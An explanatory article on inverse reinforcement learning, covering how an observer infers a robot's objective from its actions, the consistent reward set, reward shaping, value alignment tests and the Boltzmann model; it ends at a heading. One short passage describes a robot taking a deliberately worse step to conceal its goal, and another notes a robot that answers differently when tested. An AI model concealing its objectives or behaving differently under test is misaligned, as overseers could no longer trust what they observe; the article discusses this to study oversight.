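# Inferring a Robot's Objective from Its Actions, and How the Inference Fails When the Robot Is Not Optimising

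## What is being inferred, and from what?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. For example, an observer sees a delivery robot turn left at a junction, or reads the log of commands that a software agent ran, and infers what the machine is trying to do. The robot can be any artificial agent, including a language model, and the observer can be a person or a program. The observer usually has to assume how the robot gets from an objective to an action, and a wrong assumption can lead the observer to infer the wrong objective.

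The name comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The inverse problem uses the same vocabulary, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) sets out in textbook form. A *state* describes the robot's situation at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the earlier history would not improve a prediction of what comes next. For a warehouse robot, this might be its position and whether it is carrying a box. An *action* is one of the moves available in that state. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may specify a single action or assign probabilities to several. As the robot follows its policy, it produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions that the observer sees.

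The *reward function* gives a number to each state or action, and a robot that works as intended seeks a high total. That function is the robot's objective. Rewards often arrive late: in chess the result comes only at the end of the game, yet some opening moves are far better than others. The *action value*, or Q-value, takes account of this. It is the total reward that the robot can expect if it takes an action now and acts optimally from then on. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that at γ = 1 all rewards count equally and at γ = 0 only the immediate one counts. If action *a* in state *s* takes the robot to state *s′*, then

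Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the highest Q-value available in s′),

where R is the reward function, and where the second term becomes an average if chance helps to decide which state comes next.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy.

### Why an observer wants the objective

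A record of past actions would be enough if the robot never met a new situation. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of driving across a city as fast as possible. A learner that copies an expert's turns knows to turn right at a particular intersection, but not what to do at one the expert never visited. If it instead works out what the expert's routes have in common, such as high speed limits and few stop signs, it can choose a road anywhere in the city.

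The same goes for an observer who only wants to predict what the robot will do. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-driving car that has to change lanes quickly before a right turn and brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knows that this car values safety much more than efficiency will expect the braking, even in traffic that is new to both of them, while one who doesn't know this may be frightened. The passenger needs only a rough sense of the car's trade-offs, not an equation.

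Economists make a similar case for inferring preferences rather than summarising behaviour. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and has varied it so little that past data give almost no basis for predicting the effects of a lower one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Gillingham and colleagues addressed this by inferring car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computing what people with those preferences would do under other rates.

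The second use of an inferred objective is to check that the robot's objective matches what its users want. A robot can behave well in every situation observed so far and still have an objective that its users would reject, because an acceptable objective would have recommended the same actions in those situations. This use is more demanding than the first. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a false inferred objective is acceptable for imitating an agent, provided that it helps the imitation, but not for understanding the agent's motives.

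Knowing a robot's objective is not always enough to predict its actions, because they also depend on its beliefs about the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximise a known outcome score. It has learned the effects of both treatments exactly, but doctors then deploy it on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The paper gives two internal models of the disease that the AI might have, which agree on everything that anyone has observed. Under one model, the second treatment has the higher expected score for the new patients, by 0.8 to 0.2, while under the other, the first treatment does, by 0.8 to 0.4. An observer who knows the objective therefore still cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. It seems best to treat the objective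 as the part of a prediction that carries over most readily to new situations, and the robot's beliefs as a further unknown.

### The corridor

A small example avoids that complication. A robot stands in a corridor at position 0. Goal A is six steps to the left, at −6, and goal B is six steps to the right, at +6. Each step moves the robot by one position and brings a reward of −1, and the task ends when the robot reaches its goal. Rewards are not discounted. The robot and the observer both know the layout. The observer also knows that the robot is trying to reach one of the two goals and, before the robot moves, considers A and B equally likely.

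Suppose the goal is A. A step to the left costs 1 and leaves five more to go, so its action value is −6. A step to the right costs 1 and puts the robot at +1, seven steps away from A, so its action value is −8. If the goal is B the values change places: −8 for left and −6 for right. The gap of 2 is the same at every position between the goals, since a step in the wrong direction costs one unit to take and another to undo. (Discounting would shrink the numbers without changing their order. With γ = 0.9 the two values for goal A come to about −4.7 and −5.7.)

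The robot takes one step to the left. What should the observer conclude?

### Candidates, prior and behavioural model

Most people would answer "goal A" at once, but the answer draws on three things besides the step itself.

One is a set of candidate objectives. In the corridor there are two. For a self-driving car, Huang and colleagues use a range of candidates that put different weights on features of the drive, such as efficiency and distance to other cars, and they assume that the person watching knows which features matter. The observer can infer only objectives that are in the set. If a robot's actual job is to stop at a charging point at −3, an observer who considers only A and B will think it is on its way to A.

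The observer also needs a prior, which is a probability for each candidate before the robot acts. Here each candidate has a prior of one half. If a candidate's prior is zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the robot does.

The last ingredient is what Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model: an assumption about how an objective produces actions. It supplies the probability that the robot would step left if its goal were A, and the probability that it would step left if its goal were B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then combines the three:

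P(objective | behaviour) = P(behaviour | objective) × P(objective) / P(behaviour).

The vertical bar means "given". The denominator is the numerator added up over all the candidates, and it makes the results sum to one. With equal priors in the corridor, the rule reduces to

P(A | left) = P(left | A) / [P(left | A) + P(left | B)].

The action values do not appear in this formula. They are facts about the corridor and the goals, and they affect the inference only once the observer assumes something about how the robot responds to them. The table shows what the observer infers from the same single step to the left under four such assumptions.

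| How the robot chooses | P(left given A) | P(left given B) | P(A given left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better step | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the better step nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always takes the worse step | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A robot with its left and right motor cables crossed would fit the last row exactly, even though that row may look strange. Depending on the row, the conclusion ranges from certainty that the goal is A to certainty that it is B. The step therefore gives no information about the objective without a behavioural model, and an observer who feels that it obviously points to A has assumed one of the first two rows without noticing.

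Watching for longer makes the observer surer of whatever the behavioural model implies. If each choice depends only on the current state and the objective, the probabilities of successive steps multiply. For an observer who uses the second row, three steps to the left raise the probability of A from 0.9 to about 0.999. For an observer who believes in the coin, the probability stays at one half, although that observer might begin to doubt the coin. Neither observer can use these steps to distinguish a sound robot on its way to A from a robot with crossed cables on its way to B, since both go left every time.

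Much of the research on IRL is therefore about behavioural models. The two main models are perfect optimality, which is the first row, and the Boltzmann model, which is similar to the second row but graded, so that an action becomes exponentially more likely as its value rises.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists worked on this problem before machine-learning researchers did. The theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, infers consumers' preferences from their purchases: somebody who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another shows that they prefer the first. This too rests on a behavioural model, which is that people buy what they prefer. In 1973 Daniel McFadden turned the idea into a statistical method for single choices, and in 1987 John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in which each decision affects the later ones. Because people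 in the same recorded situation choose differently, both assumed that everyone chooses what is best, but partly on the basis of considerations that the researcher cannot see, so the choices look partly random from outside. Rawat and Rust show that economics and machine learning separately arrived at closely related mathematics.

In engineering, Rudolf Kalman posed an inverse problem for control systems in 1964. Stuart Russell raised the question for machine learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell first treated it formally in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They suggested that a machine could acquire a skill by inferring a skilled demonstrator's objective, and that a scientist could find out what reward function a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

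The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* offers an account of what such a finding would mean. It is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and acted sensibly on them. Bellot and colleagues illustrate it with a bear, which hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes, whether or not anything in the bear's head resembles that belief. On this view, an observer can attribute an objective to a robot without claiming that a reward function is stored in its memory. The attribution is justified if it predicts well, and it can fail if the robot's behaviour lacks the consistency that a goal would produce.

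### When the robot is the one observed

In most work on IRL, a machine learns from people. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application than the one in Google Maps. It used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Skalse and Abate also write mainly with human preferences in mind. Huang and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the robot acts and a person infers its objective, and Bellot and colleagues also study an AI system as the one being observed. Bayes' rule applies in the same way after the swap, but the observer's position is better in some respects and worse in others.

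It helps that the observer may know a good deal about how the robot works. Nobody can write down how a human being turns preferences into actions, and Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. A robot's designers, however, may have written the procedure that turns its objective into actions. An observer who can read a route planner's code and see that it always finds the optimal path has a correct behavioural model. The same code may also state the objective, in which case the observer does not need to infer it.

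In the harder case, which is also more common among modern systems, the developers know how they trained the robot but not what it came to pursue. Language models are an example. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) identifies the opacity of the learned reward function as a key limitation of current training methods and points to IRL as a way to probe it. Knowing how a system was trained still helps. Bellot and colleagues argue that if a system learned by reinforcement in a certain environment, it may be reasonable to assume that the system correctly predicts the effects of its actions there.

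Robots are also easier to experiment on. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that an observer can recover an agent's rewards, up to a constant, by watching it in two environments that respond differently enough to its actions. They call such experiments a luxury. A developer with a simulator may be able to run them routinely, though a pedestrian who meets the robot in the street cannot.

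One difficulty is that the robot's builder may have designed it with the observer in mind, though the purpose can be benign. Huang and colleagues, for example, have their car choose which driving situations to show a future passenger. On an empty motorway, a cautious car and an aggressive one both keep to their lane at the speed limit, so a demonstration there would teach the passenger nothing about the car's trade-offs. Seeing the car merge in front of another would teach the passenger a lot. To choose well, the car needs a model of how people draw conclusions, which they do only approximately.

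A robot can also use such a model to conceal its objective. In the corridor, a robot bound for A can take its first step to the right, even though the action value of that step is 2 worse than that of the better step. An observer who assumes that the robot always takes the better step will conclude with complete confidence that it is going to B.

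## What can an observer conclude if the robot always acts optimally?

An observer who assumes the robot always acts optimally can infer from each action that no other available action had a higher action value. The observer can then rule out any objective that violates even one of these comparisons. The objectives that remain form the *consistent reward set*, which contains every reward function under which the observed policy is optimal. In the corridor there are only two candidates, and one step to the left rules out B. If the observer starts from all possible reward functions, far more of them remain, but they still form a set with a simple shape.

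Ng and Russell worked out that shape in 2000, and Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. Suppose that there are finitely many states and that the robot collects a fixed reward for arriving in each. Let R be the list of those rewards. A policy π is then optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a.

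Here I is the identity matrix, P_a is the table of probabilities with which action a takes the robot from each state to each other state, and P_π is the same table for a robot that follows π. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R adds up the discounted rewards of following π from each state onwards. The left-hand side is the value of following π minus the value of taking action a once and then following π, with one entry per state. An observer who knows the environment and the policy knows everything in the formula except R, so the theorem gives a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards.

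### A worked case with two features

An environment with a thousand states has a thousand unknown rewards. To reduce the number, researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features of the state, R(s) = w·φ(s). The vector φ(s) lists the features, such as the kind of surface under the robot, and the vector w lists their weights. The value of an action is then w·μ(s, a), where μ(s, a) is the discounted total of each feature that the robot can expect to meet if it takes action a and follows its policy afterwards. If the robot chose a and rejected b, optimality implies

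w·[μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)] ≥ 0.

With two features, the weights that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a straight line through the origin. With more features, they lie on one side of a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In every case, the region is called a half-space. Each comparison between a chosen and a rejected action rules out the weights outside its half-space.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a park made up of paved cells, with weight p, and grass cells, with weight g. There is no discounting, and every route ends at the same door, so any reward for arriving cancels out. At one junction the robot can take a route of 6 paved cells or a short cut of 2 paved and 2 grass cells. It keeps to the paving, which gives

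6p ≥ 2p + 2g, or g ≤ 2p.

At another junction the choice is between 9 paved cells and a short cut of 1 paved and 2 grass cells. This time the robot takes the short cut, so

p + 2g ≥ 9p, or g ≥ 4p.

Both inequalities can hold only if p is zero or negative. If p is −1, g lies between −4 and −2. The observer has learned that both surfaces carry a penalty for the robot, which neither choice implies by itself, and that the penalty for a grass cell is two to four times the penalty for a paved one. On a graph with axes p and g, the weights consistent with both choices form a wedge with its tip at the origin.

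The observer can already make some predictions from the wedge. The robot will cross one cell of grass to avoid five paved cells, but not to avoid one. The observer can't tell whether it would cross the grass to avoid three, and seeing it make that choice would split the wedge in two and rule out one part.

The inequalities depend on the assumption that the robot always acts optimally. An observer who assumed only that the robot usually chooses well could not derive either inequality from a single choice. An observer who sees a trajectory instead of the whole policy can also conclude less, because a trajectory shows the robot's choices only in the states it visits. In this case, Amin and Singh keep every reward function that has an optimal policy matching the robot's choices in those states.

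### What perfect data leave open

Even if the observer sees the complete policy without noise, several things stay undetermined. The most awkward case is the reward function that is zero everywhere. It satisfies every inequality because it makes all actions equally good, so any policy is optimal. Amin and Singh note that no series of experiments can exclude it. A method guaranteed to recognise a robot with no preferences would misjudge some robots that have them, since an indifferent robot may behave exactly like one with a goal.

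The observer also cannot determine the scale of the rewards, since weights of −1 and −3 lead to the same behaviour as weights of −10 and −30. Nor can the observer determine the zero point, at least in a task that never ends, because adding a constant to the reward of every state changes every action value by the same amount. Amin and Singh give the example of four states with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), and regard the difference as one of units, like dollars and cents. Adding a constant does matter in a task that the robot can finish. If every step in the corridor earned 2 more, each would earn 1 instead of −1, and the optimal behaviour would be never to arrive.

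*Potential shaping* is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that the optimal policy stays the same if one picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any trajectory these additions cancel in pairs, since the robot gains the potential of each state on entering it and loses it again on leaving. Only −Φ of the starting state is left over. Every action value in state s therefore shifts by −Φ(s), whichever action it belongs to, and the ranking of the actions stays as it was. (In a task that ends, the potential of the final state has to be zero.)

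In the corridor, let the goal be A and let Φ be minus the distance to A. A step left raises the potential by 1 and a step right lowers it by 1. Adding this change to the original reward of −1 per step gives 0 for each step left and −2 for each step right. At position 0 the action values become 0 and −2 instead of −6 and −8, so the gap is still 2 and the robot still walks to A. An observer can't tell the two objectives apart however long they watch the robot in this corridor, though most people would describe the first as a wish to get to A quickly and the second as a dislike of moving right.

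Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other addition to a reward function is safe in this way without more knowledge of the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that shaping remains the only safe addition even with certain kinds of knowledge about how actions lead to new states. The ambiguity is wider for a single known environment. In the wedge, for example, ratios of 2.5 and 3.5 make the same routes optimal at both junctions. Skalse and Abate find that the ambiguity is harmless if the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment it came from, but that nobody can guarantee it will transfer to a new one.

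### Watching the robot in several environments

An observer who can change the environment can remove part of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh describe a maze in which the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x carries a reward, or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. The observer cannot tell which is true from the original maze. Moving the walls shows that y is rewarding, and another arrangement shows that the agent goes to y instead if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. Each maze adds inequalities that the true reward function must satisfy.

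More footage from the same maze would not have helped, because the agent's policy there was already known. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction: extra demonstrations in one environment reduce uncertainty about what the expert does in particular states, while seeing the same state under different dynamics can separate reward functions that had looked equally plausible. ("Dynamics" means the rules by which actions lead to new states.)

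Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can impose any dynamics. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two has the higher reward, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. In every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying for good and a lottery that sends it permanently to either the worst state or the best. The experimenter uses binary search to find the probability of the best state at which the agent is indifferent. That probability is the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

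The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For a thousand states and a precision of 0.01, about 27 are enough: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven for the lotteries. However, each experiment requires the agent's choice in every state. The method again depends on optimality, which lets the experimenter infer exactly which option is worth more from a single choice.

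Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that an observer could control an environment so completely, and also study an observer who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. From a single maze, even the best estimate they tried was wrong by more than 5 for some square, so it could confuse the main reward with the minor ones. They then chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and proved that this greedy rule needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly choose among a fixed set of dynamics, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well. Their expert isn't strictly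 optimal, because it also earns a bonus for randomness. Two sufficiently different dynamics can be enough to infer such an expert's reward, because how often it chooses each option depends on the sizes of the rewards, whereas a strictly optimal robot's choices show only which option is better.

No set of environments lets an observer rule out the all-zero reward, determine the units of reward or, in tasks without an end, detect an added constant. Whether an observer can rule out shaping depends on how the candidate rewards are defined. Amin and Singh define rewards on states alone, so the only possible shaping is an added constant. If rewards depend on actions, changing the dynamics can reveal a shaped reward. Suppose an experimenter swaps the corridor robot's controls, so that the command "left" moves it to the right. A robot rewarded for reaching A will switch to the command "right", but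 a robot penalised only for the command "right" will keep giving the command "left" and move away from A. If the penalty instead depends on the actual movement from one position to the next, both robots will switch to "right", and no other change to the dynamics will distinguish them if the discount factor stays the same.

### Why the candidates need limits

Every policy is optimal under the all-zero reward, so the claim that a robot is optimal for some objective has no content. Excluding that reward doesn't help much, because for any policy one can construct a reward that favours exactly the actions the policy takes. The claim has content only if the observer restricts the candidate rewards in advance so that some behaviour would be optimal for none of them.

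Kalman's 1964 result is a clean example of such a restriction. Control engineers often use linear controllers, which respond to a deviation in proportion to its size. Let x be the tilt of a balancing robot and u the correction that its motor applies. Without any correction the tilt grows, following ẋ = x + u, where ẋ is the rate of change of x. The controller sets u = −kx, so that ẋ = (1 − k)x, and the tilt dies away if the gain k is greater than 1. The candidate objectives are costs of the form

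the total over time of qx² + u²,

where q, which cannot be negative, is the price of deviation relative to effort. For which gains is the controller optimal under some cost of this kind?

Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal if and only if the absolute value of its return difference is at least one at all frequencies. The return difference is 1 plus the gain around the feedback loop, and when it is large, feedback does much to reduce the effect of variations in the components. In this example it is 1 + k/(iω − 1) at frequency ω, and the square of its absolute value is

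[(k − 1)² + ω²] / (1 + ω²).

For a stable controller this is at least 1 exactly when k ≥ 2. *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator* (Yokoyama, 1969) states Kalman's conditions algebraically, and here they reduce to q = k² − 2k. A gain of 3 is optimal for q = 3. A gain of 1.5 would need q = −0.75, which would reward tilting.

A controller with a gain of 1.5 keeps the robot upright, but no cost function in the family makes it optimal. Starting from x = 1, a gain of 1.5 gives a total of 1 for x² and 2.25 for u², while a gain of 2 gives 0.5 and 2. The lower gain lets the robot tilt more and also uses more effort, so nobody who cared only about those two quantities would choose it. An observer who finds this gain can conclude that the controller is not optimising any cost function in the family. The observer could never reach that conclusion if the set of possible rewards were unrestricted.

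The conclusion depends heavily on which family of costs the observer considers. If the cost may also contain the product of x and u, then (u + 1.5x)² is a candidate, and it is zero whenever the robot follows its controller, u = −1.5x. *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves a stronger result for systems that move in discrete time steps, namely that every linear controller that stabilises the system is optimal for some quadratic cost of state and input that is positive except when both are zero. So if the product is allowed, the observer again learns nothing from finding that a stable linear controller is optimal.

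### A driver's test for robots

An observer who wants to check a robot may not need to know its exact objective. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) ask only whether the robot's behaviour is acceptable to a particular person. They propose a "driver's test", a short list of questions that the person can put to any robot. They judge the robot's behaviour by the person's own reward function, R. A robot is exactly value aligned in an environment if its policy is optimal under R. It is ε-aligned if, from every starting state, its policy's total reward under R is at most ε below the best possible.

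Brown and colleagues call a robot *rational* if it has some reward function R′ and takes only actions with the highest available value under R′. Every policy is rational under the all-zero reward, so this does not limit what the robot might do. But assuming rationality lets the tester reason from behaviour to rewards and from rewards to behaviour, and extrapolate to situations outside the test.

Checking that R′ belongs to the consistent reward set of the person's preferred policy does not guarantee that the robot will follow that policy, because a reward in the set can make other policies optimal too. Suppose the person in the park has weights of −1 for paving and −3 for grass, and so wants the robot to keep to the paving at the first junction and take the short cut at the second. Weights of −1 and −2 are also in the consistent set, but they make both routes at the first junction equally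 good, so a robot with these weights may cut across the grass there. Weights of zero are in the set too, and a robot with those weights may do anything.

Brown and colleagues therefore define the *aligned reward set*, which contains R′ only if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. They show that R′ belongs to it whenever all the inequalities between good and bad actions hold strictly, with > in place of ≥. In the park there are two inequalities:

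4p′ − 2g′ > 0 and −8p′ + 2g′ > 0.

A robot with weights of −1 and −3 passes, since its values are 2 and 2, while one with weights of −1 and −5 fails, since its values are 6 and −2. The robot with weights of −1 and −2 scores 0 on one inequality and the robot with no preferences scores 0 on both, so they also fail. The tester computes the inequalities once and can use them for any number of robots, without working out what each one would do. The test can be too strict when the person regards two actions as equally good. A robot that always takes one of them is aligned, but it will fail if it ranks the other below some bad action.

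Their first theorem covers four ways to test whether a rational robot passes. It assumes that the robot's reward is a weighted sum of the same k features as the person's.

| What the tester asks for | How the tester uses the answers | Number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's reward weights | Checks the inequalities directly | 1 |
| The robot's reward in chosen states | Solves linear equations for the weights | At most k |
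| The robot's state values and action values | Subtracts the discounted value of what comes next to get the reward, then solves for the weights | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to |
| The robot's preferences between pairs of trajectories | Treats each answer as a half-space that contains the weights | A logarithmic number for a close approximation |

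In the park, where k is 2 and each action leads to a single state, the first three methods take at most one, two and four queries respectively. For preferences, Brown and colleagues describe a robot on a small island, where the person values the goal at 50, ordinary ground at −1 and water at −50. Two questions are enough: whether the robot would rather finish than wander over more ground, and whether it would rather walk on ground than in water.

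None of these methods involves watching the robot act. Its answers predict its behaviour only if it is rational, and so acts on the rewards it reports. The answers also have to be true, and the theorem does not cover a robot that responds differently when tested. Brown and colleagues consider the shared features their biggest assumption.

The tester can conclude less if they can only ask what the robot would do in a given state. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such queries can establish exact alignment, even in a small environment. Their proof uses a robot that picks its actions at random. If half of the actions in a state are good, this robot gives n good answers in a row with probability (1/2)ⁿ, which is about one in a thousand for ten queries but never zero. Assuming only that the robot is rational does not solve the problem, because acting at random is rational when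 every reward is zero. The tester could establish exact alignment if they could see the probability of every action in every state, at least when there are finitely many states and actions.

For robots that reveal only their actions, Brown and colleagues tried three rules for choosing which states to ask about. All three are designed never to fail an aligned robot, but they may pass a misaligned one. The most accurate rule picked states along trajectories that would be especially informative to someone learning the person's reward. A rule based on the inequalities needed fewer questions but was less accurate. In a driving simulator, the tester asked about preferences, and the person's reward also had to be estimated from preferences. The best tests there classified every simulated robot correctly, one of them with six questions. In a pilot with real human preferences, accuracy reached 72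 per cent.

For robots that will work in many environments, Brown and colleagues show that a tester who can build environments freely needs only two to verify ε-alignment. They use the same kind of lottery as Amin and Singh. They rescale the person's rewards to run from 0 in the worst state to 1 in the best. In every other state, the robot can either stay for good or take a lottery between the best and worst states. In one environment, the lottery's chance of reaching the best state is slightly lower than the person's reward for staying, so the robot should always stay. In the other, the chance is slightly higher, so the robot should always take the lottery.

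The margin on either side is ε(1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, it is 0.05, so a state worth 0.6 to the person comes with lotteries at 0.55 and 0.65. A robot that makes the right choice everywhere must value that state between 0.55 and 0.65 after its values are rescaled. Since this holds for all states, the robot will lose at most 1, out of a possible total of 10, in any environment with the same states and a discount factor no higher than 0.9. Amin and Singh need more experiments because they are searching for an unknown reward, whereas Brown and colleagues only have to check whether the robot's reward is close to a known one.

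Because the robot is assumed to be rational here, its choices in two tests support a guarantee about its behaviour in infinitely many environments that the tester has never seen. The guarantee also requires that the robot is not indifferent between all states. The proof assumes this without stating it, because it divides by the difference between the robot's highest and lowest rewards. An indifferent robot could make the right choices in both tests by chance and behave in any way afterwards.

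### What one mistake does

All these results are fragile because they treat every action as an exact comparison of values. In the corridor, the first step to the left has already eliminated B. Suppose the robot then turns round at −1 and steps right. If its goal were A, the values at −1 would be −5 for left and −7 for right, so this step eliminates A as well. The observer has no candidate left, and the posterior given by Bayes' rule is undefined because its numerator and denominator are both zero.

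Once the probability of A is zero, no further observation can raise it, even if the robot walks straight to A. Longer records make the problem worse, because the robot has more chances to make a mistake. A robot that takes a wrong step once in a hundred will complete a hundred steps without one only about 37 per cent of the time.

If no candidate objective fits the robot's actions, the observer at least knows that an assumption has failed. But the observer gets no such warning when a mistake happens to fit another candidate, as when a robot heading for A slips to the right on its first step and the observer sees only that step.

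The observer could add candidate objectives until one fits, such as a reward for pacing between 0 and −1, but with enough candidates one will fit any behaviour, so the assumption of optimality no longer rules anything out. Alternatively, the observer could keep A and B as the candidates and allow that a robot heading for A will sometimes step away from it.

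## How does the Boltzmann model allow for a robot's mistakes?

The Boltzmann model gives every action some probability, and gives better actions more. Under this model, a robot in state s chooses action a with probability

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b)),

where Q is the action value under the robot's objective, exp(x) means e to the power x, and the sum runs over all the available actions b. The number β is the *rationality parameter*, which cannot be negative. Some authors use its inverse, 1/β, and call it the temperature, because the formula comes from physics.

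The odds of one action over another are exp(β × the difference in their values). When β = 0, the robot picks every action equally often, whatever their values. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of every action except the best shrinks to zero, so in the limit the robot is perfectly optimal. In the corridor, a robot that tosses a coin has β = 0, and one that takes the better step nine times in ten has a β of about 1.1. A robot that always takes the worse step would need a negative β, which the model doesn't include.

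### The corridor with β = 1

If the goal is A, the action values at position 0 are −6 for left and −8 for right. With β = 1, the robot steps left with probability

exp(−6) / [exp(−6) + exp(−8)] ≈ 0.88.

If the goal is B, the robot steps left with probability 0.12. Each step to the left therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e², or about 7.4. An observer who starts with equal odds assigns A a probability of 0.88 after one step, 0.98 after two and 0.9975 after three.

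Each step to the right divides the odds by the same factor. If the robot steps left and then turns back, the observer again gives each goal a probability of one half, whereas under perfect optimality the same two steps ruled out both goals. The observer's belief depends only on the robot's current position, so at −3 the odds are about 403 to 1 whether the robot walked straight there or wandered. No candidate's probability reaches zero, so later steps can always raise it again.

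### What the model assumes about mistakes

The Boltzmann model assumes that mistakes are independent, so an earlier mistake in a given state doesn't make the robot more likely to go wrong there again. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treating each of the expert's choices as a separate draw once the action values are fixed.

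The other assumption is that worse mistakes are rarer. With two actions and β = 1, a robot chooses the worse action 12 per cent of the time if its reward is 2 lower, 1.8 per cent of the time if it is 4 lower, and only about once in 22,000 choices if it is 10 lower. A robot with crossed motor cables violates both assumptions because it makes the same mistake every time, however much reward it loses.

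If the second assumption holds, mistakes are useful to the observer. At the two junctions in the park, the choices of a perfectly optimal robot showed only that the penalty for grass was two to four times the penalty for paving. Now suppose the robot follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 and passes both junctions many times. If grass is three times as bad as paving, with weights of −3 and −1, the better route scores 2 more than the other at each junction, and the robot takes it 88 per cent of the time. If grass is 2.5 times as bad, the margins are 1 and 3, and the robot takes the better route 73 per cent of the time at the first junction and 95 per cent at the second. The observer can therefore work out the ratio exactly by counting mistakes.

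The main alternative is *ε-greedy* noise. Rawat and Rust describe an ε-greedy policy as one that takes the best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks a suboptimal action at random. Designers use it to make a learning robot try everything. In the corridor, the two models are equivalent because every mistake lowers the reward by 2, so a robot with ε = 0.12 behaves just like a Boltzmann robot with β = 1. The models differ in the park, where the ε-greedy robot takes the better route 88 per cent of the time at both junctions for any ratio between two and four, so its mistakes carry no information about the size of the rewards.

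The models also lead to different inferences from a single high-stakes action. Suppose the robot has two actions, and the one it takes is better by 10 under one objective and worse by 10 under another. A Boltzmann observer with β = 1 shifts the odds by a factor of 22,000 towards the first objective. An observer who assumes ε = 0.1 shifts them by a factor of 9. If the robot really is ε-greedy, one random slip can leave the Boltzmann observer almost certain of the wrong objective.

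### Why the exponential form?

One justification comes from the psychology of choice. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the model to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom. The axiom implies that each option has a desirability, and that people choose an option with probability equal to its share of the total desirability. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on which other options are available. The axiom does not specify how desirability depends on reward, so the exponential is a further assumption. It is a natural one because the exponential is the only smooth formula that leaves the choice probabilities unchanged when every reward rises by the same amount.

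The principle of maximum entropy provides another justification for the model. Suppose the observer knows how much reward the robot collects on average, but nothing else about how it chooses. Many sets of probabilities would produce that average. The principle recommends the set with the highest entropy, because any other choice would attribute a preference to the robot that the evidence does not support. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly the probability is spread. The recommended probabilities are proportional to exp(βR), and the average determines β.

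These arguments support different claims. Luce's axiom describes how a chooser behaves, and it may not hold for a given robot. The entropy argument is only about what an observer with very little information should assume, and an observer who has read the robot's code usually has more. Huang and colleagues get the same formula by supposing instead that the robot is optimal but the observer cannot judge exactly how good its trajectories are.

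For some robots the model is correct by design. Rawat and Rust describe soft Q-learning, a training method that adds an entropy bonus to the reward, so that the best policy is random and follows the exponential rule. In McFadden's and Rust's economic models, by contrast, the agent never randomises, but acts partly on considerations that the observer cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if those considerations shift the value of each action by a random amount drawn from a Gumbel distribution, the two agents behave identically. An action that looks inferior is not a mistake for either agent, and an observer cannot tell from any record of actions whether the robot randomises on purpose or has reasons that the observer doesn't know about.

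### Choosing between whole trajectories

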